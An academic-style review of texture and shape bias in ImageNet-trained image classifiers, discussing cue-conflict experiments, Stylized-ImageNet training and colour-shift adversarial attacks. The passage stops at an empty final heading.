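# Texture Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks as an Explanation of Colour and Texture Attacks

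## Texture, shape, colour and the attacks that change them

The standard illustration of texture bias is a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made it by transferring the texture of an elephant photograph onto a photograph of a cat. The cat's outline and face remain, but its fur is replaced by wrinkled hide. People call the animal a cat. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gave "tabby cat" as its top answer for the original cat photograph, with a score of 71.1%. For the altered picture, it gave "Indian elephant" a score of 63.9% and had no kind of cat among its top three answers.

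Texture bias is an image classifier's tendency to identify objects by their surface pattern, whereas people rely on shape. Researchers have used it to explain attacks that change a classifier's answer by altering the texture or colours of a photograph, while people still see the same object. This explanation rests on several separate claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true, although images such as a cat with elephant skin can make it seem almost self-evident.

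### The networks and the photographs

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. In 2014 it held about 14 million images under 21,841 concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In work on texture bias, the name nearly always means the subset used for a yearly contest, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs. The organisers gathered these photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people give each one a single label by hand. Training adjusts a network until its answers match the labels, and the network can use any visual property that predicts them. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) points to the many dog breeds among the classes. Dogs of different breeds have similar shapes,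 so a network needs information about their coats to tell them apart.

A convolutional network slides small windows of learned weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. Each later layer does the same with the maps produced by the layer before it. Early layers therefore respond to a few neighbouring pixels, and only later layers respond to larger structures. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with fifty layers.

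The vision transformer described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 squares for an image of 224 by 224. It turns each square into a list of numbers and then applies self-attention, which combines information from all the squares at once, from the first layer on. Every layer of a convolutional network is built to favour local structure, while a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training images. It is unclear whether this reduces texture bias. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports a higher shape bias for a vision transformer than for traditional convolutional networks, but Hermann and colleagues had found no substantial difference in networks that replace convolution with self-attention.

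### What counts as texture, shape and colour

Texture is a surface pattern, such as fur or brickwork, whose statistics are roughly the same across a region, so one patch looks much like the next. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of honeycomb, which people can still recognise when it is cut into small pieces of different sizes. Geirhos and colleagues also treat a photograph full of bottles as a texture, even though a single bottle is an object with a shape.

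Global shape is the outline and arrangement of the whole object, and local shape is the contours of its small parts. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an iPod and a comic book share a rectangular global shape but differ in local shape. The border between local shape and texture is blurry. For example, a texture made of bottles is full of bottle contours.

Colour here means hue and saturation, not brightness. An editor can shift every hue in a photograph without changing the pattern of light and dark, so brown fur turned green still looks like fur.

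### Shape bias as a number

The term "shape bias" comes from developmental psychology. From about age two, children who learn a new name for a solid object extend it to other objects of the same shape, in preference to objects of the same size, colour or texture. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) traces the finding to Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) and describes the usual procedure, in which the experimenter shows an unfamiliar object, asks which of several others is the same kind of thing, and counts how often the participant picks the one with the same shape.

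For classifiers, researchers use cue-conflict images, which join the shape of one class to the texture of another, like the cat above. Write n_s for the number of images on which the network names the shape class and n_t for the number on which it names the texture class. Then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

and texture bias is the remainder. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 such images and gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 200 answers that fit neither. Its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 600), or 25%, and its texture bias is 75%. The 200 answers that fit neither cue have dropped out of the calculation. A far worse network with 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 920 that fit neither would also score 25%. Kim and colleagues object to the measure on this ground: a network that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80%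 and 20%.

Hermann and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 named the shape on 11.7% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 48.4%, for a shape bias of 19.5%. The other 40% of its answers matched neither and were discarded from the ratio. The ratio can also rise with hardly any improvement on shape. When they trained a ResNet-50 with about half of its images passed through a Sobel filter, which keeps mainly the edges, shape bias rose to 24.8%. Shape answers rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 38.9%. If texture answers had not changed, shape bias would have been 20.9%. A higher shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become better at shape or worse at texture, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

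### The attacks

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier err. Much of the research concerns norm-bounded attacks, in which the attacker looks for a pattern δ that changes the classifier's answer when added to an image x, so that F(x + δ) ≠ F(x), while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for instance as the largest change to any one pixel value, and the attacker sets ε so low that people hardly notice the difference.

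A semantic attack replaces the limit on pixel changes with a condition on human perception. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) writes Ω for the human visual system and F for the classifier, and looks for an altered version x* of an image x such that Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x). People see the same object in both images but the classifier changes its answer, however much the pixel values have changed. The paper's attack shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) presents two attacks, one that recolours parts of a photograph and one that adds texture from another image. Nobody can compute Ω, so an attacker has to choose a type of change that should leave the object recognisable to people, and then check with people that it does.

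Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target network's design and weights, and can calculate which change to each pixel would push the answer in the desired direction. In a transfer attack, the attacker does this calculation on another network, the surrogate, and tries the result on the target. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) uses only the scores that the target returns, and learns by trial and error where to paste small textured patches.

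The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the network gives a wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and only that answer counts as a success.

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack produced it. The white-box texture attack of Bhattad and colleagues made three standard convolutional networks give the attacker's chosen answer on about 98% of images or more. With rates so close to 100%, it is hard to tell which network is more vulnerable. When the attacked images were tried on a network other than the surrogate, the success rate was between 20% and 35%. Rates in this range leave more room for comparison, but a target with a low rate may resist changes of texture, or it may just differ from the surrogate, so that a change fitted to one network has little effect on the other.

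### The explanation as an argument

Put in steps, the explanation runs as follows.

1. A standard ImageNet network gives more weight to texture than to shape, and people give more weight to shape.
2. The attack changes the texture of an object and keeps its shape.
3. The attack therefore alters the information that mostly decides the network's answer and spares the information that mostly decides a person's.
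4. So the network errs where people do not.

The main support for step 1 is the cue-conflict experiment, in which people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that fitted either cue, while a ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%. Some of the most direct evidence for the whole chain comes from computer graphics, where an experimenter can change an object's surface without changing its geometry. *3DB* (2021), which presents a rendering tool for finding faults in vision models, wrapped eight 3D objects in seven animal skins and showed them to a ResNet-18 in many poses. On images the network had classified correctly with the original surface, the new skins cut accuracy by 90 to 95%.

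Accuracy dropped strikingly, even though nobody had optimised the skins against the network. The drop has two possible explanations. The network may have treated the skin as evidence for an animal, as the texture-bias explanation requires, or the odd combination may have been so unlike its training images that its answers became unreliable in general.

There is also a gap between step 1 and the attacks. Cue-conflict images replace the texture wholesale, and the bias score records which cue the network follows. An attack usually makes a subtler change that is tailored to the network. The texture attack of Bhattad and colleagues, for example, alters an image both to match the texture of another photograph and to raise the network's score for the target class. Some of its success may come from the added texture, and some from other pixel changes that affect the network's scores. Bhattad and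 colleagues cite the texture bias result and reasonably conclude that attackers can exploit ImageNet networks by altering texture, but the success rate alone doesn't show how much of the effect comes from texture.

### Why colour needs a further premise

Texture bias alone does not explain colour attacks. A uniform shift of hue preserves both shape and texture, so a network that relied only on those two, however much it favoured one over the other, would give the same answer as before.

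Older evidence suggests that ImageNet-trained networks rely less on colour than on shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used the features of Inception, an ImageNet-trained network, to test whether an image lay closer to one that matched it in shape or one that matched it in colour. The shape match was closer 68% of the time on one set of images and 97% on another. Hosseini and Poovendran cited this result when they introduced their colour attack, which they based on the human shape bias rather than on texture bias. The 2017 result is compatible with the later work on texture. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination* notes that the early tests may have shown a preference for shape only because they compared shape with colour. A network could well rely most on texture, then on shape, then on colour. In that case, texture bias gives no reason to expect colour attacks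 to work, and if anything they should be weak.

The argument needs a separate claim, that the network ties certain colours to certain classes, so that a wrong colour counts as evidence for a wrong class. Bhattad and colleagues saw signs of this when they let their recolouring attack use any colours. Attacks aimed at "golf cart" tinted the picture green, like the grass in most golf-cart photographs, and one aimed at "tench", a fish, turned a grey road blue. The recoloured images also contain patches that differ in colour but not in brightness, which is rare in photographs, and Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the network may instead fail because its training images included nothing similar. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks recognised greyscale pictures just as well as coloured ones. That result doesn't rule out an effect of false colour, which can add evidence for another class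 rather than only removing evidence, as greyscale does.

The two cases are hard to separate completely. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the texture in a cue-conflict image brings colour and bits of local shape with it (elephant skin is grey as well as wrinkled), and that a choice between shape and texture leaves no option for colour. If some "texture" answers are partly responses to colour, the measured bias is more relevant to colour attacks than its name implies, and it is weaker evidence about texture.

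### Four predictions

Researchers can use texture bias to explain any successful texture attack after the fact. A better test of this explanation is to change the network's bias and attack it again.

If the explanation is right, a network with more shape bias should resist texture attacks better than an otherwise similar network with less. Yang and colleagues predict this for their textured patches, writing that networks designed to overcome texture bias "should be more robust" to them. Two versions of ResNet-50 trained by Geirhos and colleagues would allow the comparison. The version trained on ImageNet had a shape bias of 22%, while the version trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which is ImageNet redrawn in the styles of random paintings, had a shape bias of 81%. The second network still chose texture in about a fifth of the cases where it followed either shape or texture, so it should be more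 resistant to texture attacks but not immune.

If texture bias explains texture attacks, shape-biased networks should gain more robustness against those attacks than against norm-bounded pixel noise. Training on unusual images might make a network more robust in general, for reasons unrelated to shape, but it would then improve by a similar margin against every attack. A gain concentrated on texture attacks would be much harder to explain that way. Hermann and colleagues suggest more broadly that texture bias may be related to adversarial vulnerability as a whole, because attacks may exploit patterns that carry information about the class but that people cannot see. If so, shape-biased networks should also gain against norm-bounded attacks, and an equal gain on both would count against the narrow explanation but not the broad one.

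If texture bias explains these attacks, resistance to them should rise with shape bias. A series of networks with gradually increasing shape bias would test this better than a comparison of two networks, which can differ in many other ways. Hermann and colleagues produced such a series by adding colour distortion, blur and noise to the training of a ResNet-50 and cropping its training images less severely, which raised its shape bias in stages from 19.5% to 62.2%. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, so a fair test would attack only images that each network classifies correctly before the attack. Even if resistance rose steadily along the series, shape bias might not be the cause, because training with blur and noise might protect a network directly.

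Finally, the errors should move towards the class whose texture the attacker added. They do for the cat with elephant skin, where the network's top answer is "Indian elephant". An untargeted success rate does not measure this, because it counts all wrong answers alike. If the errors scatter over unrelated classes, the attack has disrupted the network without adding evidence for any particular class. In a targeted attack, the optimisation pushes the answer towards the chosen class whether or not texture is responsible. The best evidence would come from using textures that nobody has fitted to the network and recording which wrong answers it gives.

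## The cue-conflict experiment and Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues used cue-conflict images because a simpler test was hard to interpret. In that test, they removed texture by reducing photographs of objects to black silhouettes and edge drawings, which they showed to people and to four ImageNet-trained networks. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was wider on the edge drawings. A reliance on texture would explain these results, but so might training only on photographs, which look very different from line drawings. The researchers therefore needed images that looked broadly like photographs but whose shape and texture indicated different objects.

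### Making the images

The cue-conflict images were made from 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures. Both sets covered the same 16 everyday categories, including bear, bottle, car, clock and knife, with ten objects and three textures per category. Most of the photographs came from web image searches.

The experimenters kept a photograph only if all four networks classified it correctly, and replaced any that failed. Without this rule, a network might fail to answer "elephant" for a cat covered in elephant skin because it couldn't recognise the skin on its own, and the main result would mean little. The rule also meant that the networks' classifications determined which pictures counted as good examples of a texture, though people recognised nearly all of them too.

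To join an object to a texture, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer. A trained network processes both photographs, and the method then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it meets two conditions as nearly as possible. The network's responses to the new picture should match its responses to the object photograph place by place, which preserves the layout. The correlations between filters should match those for the texture photograph. If filter i responds with strength F_ik at position k, these correlations are

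G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Because the sum runs over all positions, G records which patterns occur together but not where they occur, so it can represent texture.

Pairing each of the 16 shape categories with each of the 16 texture categories gives 256 pairings. The experiment used five images for each pairing, making 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations of the photographs. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category (a bicycle with bicycle texture, for example), because their cues did not conflict.

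Hermann and colleagues point out that the test images are not independent of the kind of network under test, because style transfer uses the features of an ImageNet-trained network. "Texture" in this experiment is therefore partly what such a network encodes as texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* has since raised broader objections to setting cues in conflict at all.

### What people and networks answered

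Ten people each classified all 1,280 images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds (the paper's main text gives 300, but only 200 fits its stated trial length of 2.2 seconds). A patch of noise then covered the screen to limit further visual processing, and the participant had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue, and the experimenters told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the experimenters mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

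When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. All four networks chose the texture more often than the shape: VGG-16 in 82.8% of such answers, ResNet-50 in 77.9%, GoogLeNet in 68.8% and AlexNet in 57.1%.

The differences among the networks are less reliable than the difference between the networks and people. Geirhos and colleagues later tested versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 built in other software and trained with the now-standard random cropping. Hermann and colleagues report that these versions had texture shares of 74.7% for AlexNet, up from 57.1%, and 90.8% for VGG-16. AlexNet's design was essentially the same in both tests, so its lower texture share in the first test probably came from how it was trained.

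The human figure of 95.9% also needs care, because it may reflect an inability to identify the textures more than a preference for shape. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but they still mostly chose the shape. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that the participants had named the right texture on only 14.2% of trials, where guessing would give 6.25%. Kim and colleagues had 88 people classify a sample of the images and measured how far they agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures.

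This matters little for the explanation of texture attacks, which needs people to keep recognising the object after its texture has changed. They did, whether they discounted the texture or could not identify it. But the 95.9% figure does not measure how much weight people give to shape when both cues are equally clear.

Restricting answers to 16 categories also affects the networks' scores. Kim and colleagues compared answers from the full list of 1,000 classes with those from the restricted list, averaged over a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. The networks named the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21% with the full list, and on 20% and 30% with the restricted list. The restriction increased shape answers more than texture answers, so the original procedure, if anything, understated the networks' texture bias on these images. It also made them appear to recognise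 shapes more often than they do when choosing from all 1,000 classes.

The texture bias also appeared in a very deep network, a very wide one and a compressed one. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues avoided style transfer and cut texture photographs to the outline of an object, such as a clock-shaped piece of fur. People again preferred the shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. Geirhos and colleagues consider these results much harder to interpret because the cut-outs do not separate shape and texture cleanly. The size of the bias evidently depends on how the experimenter creates the conflict between shape and texture.

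### Training data without useful texture

Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) is a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. One lemur may get the brushwork of a seascape and the next that of a portrait, but each keeps its outline and its label.

Stylized-ImageNet was made with AdaIN, a fast form of style transfer, while the cue-conflict test images were made with a slower iterative method. AdaIN was chosen partly for its speed, since over a million photographs had to be redrawn. Using two methods was also meant to prevent a network from doing well on the test merely because it had got used to the quirks of one stylizing program.

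They used BagNets to check that texture was gone. These are modified ResNet-50s that see an image only through small square patches and ignore how the patches are arranged. A BagNet can learn what fur looks like but not where the ears are in relation to the tail. The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring answers. Each network was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on.

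| Network | Patch width | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | unrestricted | 92.9% | 79.0% |

In the first row, each patch is 9 by 9 pixels, less than 0.2% of a standard 224-pixel image. Such patches are still enough to classify seven in ten ImageNet photographs correctly by this measure, but they are nearly useless on SIN.

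In the third row, a network limited to 33-pixel patches still reaches 48.9% on SIN, even though each patch covers only about 2% of the image, too little for the outline of most objects. The network probably uses local shapes that survive the repainting, such as an eye or a wheel rim. SIN therefore blocks texture without forcing a network to rely entirely on global shape. This may be less of a concern for the cue-conflict test images. When Hermann and colleagues trained a BagNet-17 on cue-conflict images, it learned to classify texture better than shape, which suggests that identifying the shape in these images requires more than very small patches.

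### Gains and losses after training on SIN

An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches only 16.4% top-5 accuracy on SIN, while a ResNet-50 trained on SIN reaches 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the cue-conflict images, the SIN-trained network has a shape bias of 81%, against 22% for the ordinary network. Gavrikov and Keuper measured both networks again in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* and got 81% and 21%.

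Geirhos and colleagues started the network "trained on SIN" from ImageNet-trained weights, which they found gave better results than starting from scratch, and then trained it on SIN for 60 epochs (passes through the data). So a network that already has a texture bias can lose most of it when the training images change.

Training on SIN lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Without any attack, the ordinary ResNet-50's top answer is correct for 76.1% of ImageNet test photographs, compared with 60.2% for the SIN-trained network.

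The SIN-trained network was more accurate than the ImageNet-trained one under almost every distortion in one set of tests, which included several kinds of noise, lowered contrast and filtering. It approached human accuracy on these tests without having trained on any of the distortions. The exception was blur, which Geirhos and colleagues suggest is because paintings contain too much fine detail and the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

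The SIN-trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 image corruptions. Its average error score, where lower is better, was 77.3, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary network. It did better on noise but worse on most kinds of blur, changes of brightness and JPEG compression. Part of this deficit comes from its lower accuracy on clean photographs. A network trained on SIN and ImageNet together did much better, scoring 69.3. It is doubtful that shape bias produces such gains, and *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) became the main challenge to that idea.

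The paper includes no adversarial attacks, either norm-bounded or semantic. The "robustness" in its full title means robustness to distortions such as noise, blur and fog, which are the same for every network, whereas an attacker searches for a change that fools a particular network. The results therefore don't show how the SIN-trained network would fare against such a search.

The cue-conflict images resemble one kind of texture attack, because they replace an object's surface and people mostly still recognise the object. They also help test whether errors move towards the class of the added texture. In the measurements of Hermann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 named the shape on 11.7% of images and the texture on 48.4%. More than half of the 88.3% of answers that missed the shape therefore named the texture's category, compared with about 7% if those answers had been spread evenly over the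 15 wrong categories. This is good evidence that texture pulls the network towards a specific answer when the surface is completely replaced, but an attack that makes a subtler change may work differently.

### The three released networks

Geirhos and colleagues released three retrained versions of ResNet-50. The first is the SIN-trained network. The second was trained on SIN and ImageNet together for 45 epochs. The third, Shape-ResNet, started from the second and was trained for another 60 epochs on ImageNet alone. In their paper, they report a shape bias of 81% for the first version. They compare the other two on accuracy, object detection and robustness to corruptions, but don't report their shape bias.

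The table lists figures from Geirhos and colleagues. Detection is a score for locating objects on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard benchmark, and higher is better.

| Network | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| SIN-trained network | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| SIN and ImageNet together | not reported | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
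| Shape-ResNet | not reported | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Shape-ResNet's shape bias probably fell back towards the ordinary network's level. Its last 60 epochs were on ImageNet alone, where texture predicts the class again, and 60 epochs on Stylized-ImageNet had been enough to remove most of the SIN-trained network's texture bias. Fine-tuning on ImageNet also reduced shape bias in CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that the shape bias of one large CLIP vision transformer fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. However, Shape-ResNet's fine-tuning changed the weights in smaller steps than its earlier training, so some shape bias may have survived.

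Kim and colleagues tested a group of three ResNet-50s trained to favour shape, taken from Geirhos and colleagues and one other study. On the original cue-conflict images, the group's preference for shape did not differ significantly from that of an ordinary ResNet-50. They also built a second test without style transfer, using separate images for shape and texture, and there the group preferred shape significantly more than the ordinary network did. Training for shape may therefore have effects that the usual test does not detect, but the group result shows little about any one of the three networks.

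The uncertainty about Shape-ResNet's bias matters for later attacks because researchers have used it as their example of a shape-biased network. Its name and excellent accuracy make it an attractive choice. But if its texture bias is back at the ordinary level, the texture-bias explanation predicts that texture attacks will fool it as easily as an ordinary ResNet-50, so their success can't count against the explanation. Anyone who wants to use Shape-ResNet as a shape-biased network would first need to measure its bias. The SIN-trained network, with a shape bias of 81%, offers a much clearer contrast.

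Extra variety in the training images would explain the object detection gains in the table better than shape bias, the explanation Geirhos and colleagues gave. They reasoned, reasonably, that a shape-based representation would help because a box drawn around an object follows its outline. But the network with a shape bias of 81% gained nothing, and the two networks that improved were the ones whose retraining also included ordinary photographs.

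### Where the bias comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is hard for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, training them to classify by shape in some runs and by texture in others. Their cleanest test used Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The large letter served as the shape and the small letters as the texture, and in principle both are equally recoverable. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned it from fewer examples, so the design of these networks does not prevent them from using shape.

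Ordinary ImageNet training must therefore be steering networks away from shape. A large part of this effect comes from random cropping, a routine training step that has little to do with the photographs themselves and that preserves texture but often removes shape. Each time the network sees a photograph, it gets a random rectangle covering anything from 8% to 100% of the picture, enlarged to full size. A small rectangle from a photograph of a bear may contain no outline, but it will still contain fur.

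Hermann and colleagues compared random cropping with cropping from the centre of the photograph. Centre cropping raised shape bias in all four networks: from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet, from 11.2% to 15.8% for VGG-16, from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50 and from 23.1% to 27.9% for Inception-ResNet v2. It also lowered accuracy each time, by 5.9 points for ResNet-50, because random cropping also gives a network more varied training examples.

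Changing the appearance of the training images also raised shape bias. When applied to half of the images, Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, colour distortion raised it to 25.8%, and blur raised it to 25.2%. Rotating the images by quarter turns made no difference. Colour distortion, which shifts the colours at random and sometimes removes them, is the most relevant to attacks on colour. It cut texture answers from 48.4% to 44.2% of images without changing the pattern of the surface, so some of the answers counted as texture may have depended on colour. It did not reduce accuracy.

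The effects add up over the series of networks that ended with a shape bias of 62.2%. Shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of images, and texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. The share of answers that fit neither cue hardly changed, so these networks replaced texture answers with shape answers. That makes them better for testing the explanation than a network whose shape bias rose only because it became worse at texture.

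The training objective mattered less, and its effect was hard to separate from that of the images. Results varied widely among networks trained without class labels, and one of them, SimCLR, reached 37.0%. But SimCLR trains on images that have been cropped, colour-distorted and blurred, and an ordinary network trained with labels on images altered the same way reached 40.4%. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the training data are the most important factor.

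"Data" in that conclusion mostly means how the photographs are processed before they reach the network. Replacing ImageNet with another collection of photographs does not seem to help much. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar texture bias in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection. Gavrikov and Keuper measured a shape bias of 21% in a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional photographs, the same as in their ordinary network. The bias probably comes more from training on ordinary photographs in the usual way than from peculiarities of ImageNet, such as its many dog breeds.

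A texture-biased network may still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues kept the weights of trained networks fixed and fitted a simple classifier to the responses of their inner layers, to test whether it could identify the shape and texture in cue-conflict images. Using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the classifier identified shape correctly 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6%. For ResNet-50, it identified shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9%. Shape accuracy then fell in the layers closer to the output. When a network classifies a cat with elephant texture as an elephant, its inner layers often still contain enough information for another classifier to identify the cat's shape, but its final layers give that information little weight.

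## Images with shifted hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran based their colour attack on the human shape bias and published it before the cue-conflict experiment of Geirhos and colleagues. They reasoned that a person will still recognise an object in the wrong colours, so a classifier should too. Later papers call the attack SAE or SemAdv.

### A search over two numbers

A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue. The attack converts these into hue, saturation and value, each between 0 and 1. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, which runs from red through yellow, green, blue and magenta back to red. Saturation is colourfulness, with grey at 0. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue amounts, and Hosseini and Poovendran treat it as the part that holds the object's structure.

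The attack adds one number, δ_H, to the hue of every pixel and another, δ_S, to the saturation of every pixel:

h* = (h + δ_H) mod 1

s* = s + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1

v* = v

Shifting all the colours in a picture by the same amount might turn a green frog on brown leaves into a blue frog on green leaves. Shifting each pixel by a different amount would cover the picture in coloured noise.

The attacker finds the hue and saturation shifts by trial and error, using only the classifier's predictions. The first try changes only the hue, by a random amount. Later tries also change the saturation, within limits that widen steadily, so the search tends to find small saturation changes first. It stops at the first wrong prediction or after 1,000 tries.

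Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. It reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try, a single random change of hue, fooled the network on a little over 14% of images, and further searching produced the rest of the drop.

If a network misclassifies only 1 in 200 of the possible recolourings of a photograph, a search of a thousand random recolourings will still find an error with probability 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. The attack shows that nearly every photograph in the test has some recolouring that the network misclassifies, but the network may still classify most recolourings correctly.

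Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection against shifts in hue and saturation. The accuracy of a network trained that way fell from 87.3% to 8.4% under attack. Training a VGG16 on randomly recoloured images helped far more, leaving it with 69.1% accuracy under attack.

These networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the paper doesn't measure their texture bias, so its results can't be used to link the attack to the bias found in ImageNet networks.

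The attack also changes perceived brightness, even though it keeps value fixed. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, but the usual greyscale formula, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, gives 0.89 for yellow and 0.11 for blue. A yellow bird has a faint outline against a white sky, and shifting its hue to blue would make the outline strong. Lowering the saturation to 0 would turn a bird of either colour white, and the outline would vanish. Real photographs are rarely so extreme, but some of the attack's success may come from changes in contrast.

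### Missing colour and misleading colour

The attack's success is compatible with *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, which reported that ImageNet-trained networks are biased towards shape over colour. The test for that bias only compares an image's distances to a shape match and a colour match. In one triple, the image was a silver tuning fork, the shape match was a black tuning fork and the colour match was a silver guitar capo. The black fork can be closer than the capo to the silver fork and still be far enough away for a classifier to label it differently.

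The preference also varied greatly among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, although they classified images about equally well. The two image sets were small, with 50 triples in one (ten sets of objects, each on five backgrounds) and 30 in the other.

The attack's success is also consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that networks classify greyscale images well. Converting an image to greyscale only removes evidence about its class, whereas giving it the wrong colour can add evidence for the wrong class.

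Suppose a network adds up evidence for "frog" against "ship". In a photograph of a frog, shape and texture put "frog" ahead by 2 points, and the green colour adds 1 more. In greyscale the lead shrinks to 2 points, so the network still answers "frog". But if blue counts as 3 points for "ship", because the ships in the training photographs are surrounded by water, a blue frog is classified as a "ship" by 1 point. If most other hues are worth less than 2 points either way, the network relies more on shape and texture than on colour for most hues and classifies greyscale images well, but a search over hues will eventually try blue and cause an error.

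Wrong colours might instead cause errors simply because they are unfamiliar. If they mislead the network by resembling another class's colours, it should mistake blue frogs for ships more often than for deer. Hosseini and Poovendran tried to force particular wrong answers and succeeded in 35.4% of attempts, or about three of the nine wrong classes per image. So changing the colours can push an image towards several different classes, but Hosseini and Poovendran don't report whether those classes usually have the new colours.

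### Negative images

The same research group had already tried a more drastic change in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017), replacing every red, green and blue value x with 1 − x, as in a photographic negative. Edges stay in place, but light areas become dark and each hue becomes its opposite.

A convolutional network's accuracy on photographs of German traffic signs fell from 98.5% to 12.7% when the photographs were turned into negatives. Random guessing would give about 4%. Ten people did the same task by matching each image to reference pictures of the 43 kinds of sign. Their accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 97.3%, although nobody had told them that some images were negatives.

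This is good evidence that people can still name the object after a change that ruins a network's accuracy, at least when they have a list of distinctive signs to choose from. It is much weaker evidence about hue, because reversing light and dark was enough to cause the failure. When the researchers repeated the test in greyscale, the network's accuracy fell just as far, from 98.1% to 12.3%.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 did better, with 39% to 48% accuracy on negatives. Hosseini and colleagues suggest this is because colours vary more within each CIFAR-10 class. Birds come in many colours, for example, so a network trained on enough of them learns not to depend on any one colour.

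A follow-up study supports the idea that training determines how a network handles such changes. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 in three ways:

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| Ordinary images and negatives, same labels | 78.3% | 78.5% |
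| Ordinary images and negatives, negatives given another class's label | 75.4% | 4.2% |

The third network learned, for instance, to call an ordinary car an "automobile" and its negative a "bird", which it could not have done from shape alone. Yet its accuracy on ordinary photographs was within about four points of the others', so this measure is a poor predictor of how a network will respond to altered photographs.

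The benefit of training on negatives can also carry over to new classes. Training on negatives from nine of the ten classes raised accuracy on negatives from the remaining class from 38.7% to 75.8%. This worked only with batch normalisation, a common training step that rescales the responses inside each layer. Without it, accuracy was 15.6%.

### Do the altered images still pass with people?

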